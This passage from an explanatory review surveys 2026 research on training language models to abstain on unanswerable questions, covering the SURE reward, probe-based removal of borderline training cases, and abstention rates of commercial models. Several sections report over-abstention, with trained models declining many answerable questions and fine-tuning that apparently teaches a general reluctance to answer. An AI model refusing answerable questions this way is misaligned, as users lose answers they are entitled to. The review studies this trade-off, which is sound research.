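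AbstentionBench measured how well abstention carried over to unanswerable questions, none of which were in the training data. Average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model.

It is hard to tell how much of that is good judgement. About 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a program that declined every pooled question would have a precision of 0.447, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.618, which is higher than the chat model's F1 and not far below GracefulRL's. The trained model's prompt also told it to reply "I don't know" if it was not confident, which may have helped it in the comparison. Arora and colleagues do not report what share of the answerable questions it declined, and they note that it treats very hard problems and unanswerable ones alike.

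### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues started from the observation that reasoning models often mention missing information early and then carry on. On unanswerable questions, the first mention came within about the first quarter of the reasoning. Their method, SURE, makes the rest of the reasoning costly:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence in which the model says something is missing. If the model never says so, the last term is zero. If a model first says so in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then correctly abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops and abstains at sentence 6 instead, it earns 0.917. If it writes all 20 sentences and then makes up an answer, it earns 0.125.

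The formula gives a made-up answer 0.5 if the reasoning never mentions the gap. This has the odd side effect that a wrong answer earns more when the model misses the problem than when it notices the problem and answers anyway. Correct abstention still always earns more than 0.5.

About 60% of the training data was unanswerable. The data came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, whose unanswerable maths problems each lack one detail. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, training improved abstention on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average, lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3 percentage points, and shortened reasoning by 44%.

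The test questions were new, but they came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to unfamiliar kinds of questions. It has separate results for subjective and false-premise questions. The table shows AbstentionBench averages for the 4B models, with two simpler rewards for comparison.

| Training | Subjective and false-premise questions declined | Other unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions from the subjective and false-premise sets | Accuracy on other answerable questions |
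|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy alone | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Accuracy with a length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |

Rewarding correct abstention as much as a correct answer caught the most false premises, but it also reduced accuracy the most on answerable questions from the same datasets. SURE avoided that loss but caught fewer false premises. Only 17% of the AbstentionBench test questions belonged to these two groups, so the first and third columns are based on few examples.

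Over-abstention was still considerable. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, the SURE model declined 18.4% of answerable questions, compared with 33.3% for the probe that Liu and colleagues used to interrupt reasoning. Other figures suggest that longer training may reduce accuracy on answerable questions. The three 4B models correctly solved 92% to 95% of answerable grade-school maths problems partway through training, but 72% to 76% at the end. If both sets of results come from the same test, the loss is much larger than 3 points.

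A stopping rule can use the same early signs without any retraining. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stops the reasoning when their density exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set from the highest density in each of n reasoning traces on answerable questions. With 99 traces and a target of stopping at most 5% of answerable questions, it is the 95th-smallest of these values. The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the sample, but no unanswerable questions are needed to set the threshold. The rule depends on the model expressing doubt, so it would not stop a model that accepts a false premise without comment.

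### Removing borderline cases from the training data

Another approach is to fine-tune a model based on which questions it already answers correctly. The developer asks it many answerable questions, keeps the correct answer as the training target where the model was right, and substitutes "I don't know" where it was wrong. One problem is that this treats lucky guesses as knowledge and slips as ignorance, so very similar questions can get opposite targets.

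An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove the doubtful cases with a linear probe in four steps:

1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a probe on its hidden states to predict which it gets right.
2. For each remaining training question, calculate how far its hidden state x lies from the probe's dividing line, |w · x + b| / |w|.
3. Keep the 25% of questions that lie farthest away.
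4. Fine-tune the model on those, with "I don't know" as the target where the probe predicts failure.

The probe's AUROC was below 0.6 on the tenth of questions closest to the line. An and colleagues measure reliability by combining F1 for answering with F1 for abstaining. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on this measure after training on the quarter of questions farthest from the line, 74.6 after training on a middle quarter, and 73.2 after training on the nearest quarter.

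The training questions were all answerable, so An and colleagues next tested the models on unanswerable ones. They used SelfAware, ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities, and FalseQA, whose questions contradict common sense. The table shows the share of these questions that each model declined. The standard method trains on all cases, and the figures for the new method use the hidden state before the answer.

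| Model and training | ALCUNA | FalseQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 98.3% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, borderline cases removed | 98.2% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 78.2% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, borderline cases removed | 94.5% | 67.6% | 88.3% |

Training on trivia clearly carried over to questions with no answer. For Qwen, removing borderline cases helped a lot with invented entities but did not help with false premises. An and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts give a model an illusion of knowledge. This explanation is consistent with the contrast between invented countries and false premises in earlier tests.

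The table leaves out answerable questions in the same style, though, so a model that declined almost everything would also score close to 100%. Another experiment suggests that over-abstention was part of the reason for the high scores. When the researchers supplied passages that contained the answers, the original model got 71.2% of questions right and 28.8% wrong. After fine-tuning with borderline cases removed, it got 51.5% to 55.8% right, depending on which hidden state the probe used, and 9.2% wrong. Fine-tuning eliminated about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also more than a fifth of the right ones.

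### How many answerable questions trained models refuse

Li, Zhou and colleagues make the trade-off easier to see by testing several kinds of training on the same benchmark, each with an ordinary prompt and one that explicitly invited abstention. Before the usual maths training, their own method has models judge which of two reasoning traces is more trustworthy. It uses about 70,000 such comparisons, all on maths problems with known answers.

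Their published rates also reveal how many answerable questions each model declined. If a model declines a share a of all questions with precision P and recall R, then unanswerable questions make up u = aP/R of the test, and the share of answerable questions it declined is:

a(1 − P) / (1 − u)

The table applies this to the 4B models. "Abstention rewards" means additional reinforcement learning on a mix of answerable questions, questions with missing information and questions that resemble false-premise questions.

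| Training | Unanswerable declined, ordinary prompt | Answerable declined, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable declined, abstention invited | Answerable declined, abstention invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 43% | 4% | 63% | 10% |
| Maths, then abstention rewards | 48% | 5% | 72% | 18% |
| Trace comparison, then maths | 50% | 4% | 62% | 9% |

Abstention rewards changed little unless the prompt invited abstention, and then refusals of answerable questions nearly doubled. Inviting abstention in the prompt had a larger effect than either kind of training.

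Trace comparison improved abstention without showing the model any unanswerable questions. But under the ordinary prompt, the model still answered half of them, and the 14B model was hardly better, abstaining on 52%.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on about 23,000 unanswerable maths problems mixed with 57,000 answerable ones. This raised abstention F1 across AbstentionBench, most of which isn't about maths, so the effect generalised to new kinds of question. But the models also abstained on some answerable questions. With an ordinary prompt, the 14B model got 76.7% of answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for the model that had learned by comparing traces. When the prompt invited abstention, the figures were 68.1% and 84.0%. The fine-tuning seems to have partly taught a general reluctance to answer.

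### Leading models in late 2026

Current commercial models differ greatly in how readily they abstain, but this is a poor guide to whether they abstain on the right questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, using high reasoning effort. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They also made a second version of each question, in which they replaced the right answer with another wrong one.

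When the right answer was available, two OpenAI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, almost never abstained. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

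Astra had the best overall score. According to its published rates, when the right answer was among the options, it chose that answer about 34% of the time and a wrong one only 3% of the time, so it was very accurate when it answered. When the right answer was missing, it chose a wrong one 26% of the time. If it had known the right answers without seeing the options, removing those answers should have raised abstention by about 34 points, but abstention rose by only 11. On many questions, it was probably choosing the option that seemed best among those listed.

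Unlike a question with a false premise, every question in this test has an answer, which the researchers left out of the options. The findings are also obscure, and a model that doesn't know one is right to abstain even when the answer is listed, so the 63% is not purely over-abstention.

Developers' reports concentrate on factual questions in general. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy is slightly lower. The net accuracy score must therefore penalise wrong answers, and the additional wrong answers outweighed the additional right ones. Anthropic also reports a marked improvement in hallucination from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Neither statement separates false premises from ordinary gaps in knowledge,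 so a better score on either measure could come entirely from answerable questions.

### Good abstention with uninformative probabilities

A model can abstain well even if its token probabilities are useless for a threshold. For example, it might reply "I don't know" at the right times and give every other answer a probability of 0.99, in which case it needs no threshold. Another model might answer everything but give its wrong answers noticeably lower probabilities, so it is safe only with a threshold that withholds low-probability answers.

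Better abstention can lower the AUROC of a model's confidence scores. In the earlier table of eight invented answers, four should have been withheld, and confidence separated those from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.875. Suppose training teaches the model to decline the question about the dog's dose and two that it got wrong, about Finland and hafnium. It now answers five questions and makes one mistake, the year of Curie's literature prize, so the error rate falls from 50% to 20%. But the AUROC falls to 0.5, because training removed the errors that a threshold could have caught, and the remaining mistake has a score of 0.88, higher than two of the four correct answers.

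Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths. One method trained models to state a confidence that matched their accuracy, and software then withheld answers below a threshold. GracefulRL, which trains the decision whether to answer, solved more problems at the same error rate. The confidence produced by the first method was sometimes very coarse, with the 1.7B model using only the values 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In the 4B model, confidence became better calibrated during training while accuracy fell, because the reward combined the two. The comparison covered stated confidence on answerable problems, so it does not show whether either kind of training would lower token probabilities when a premise is false.
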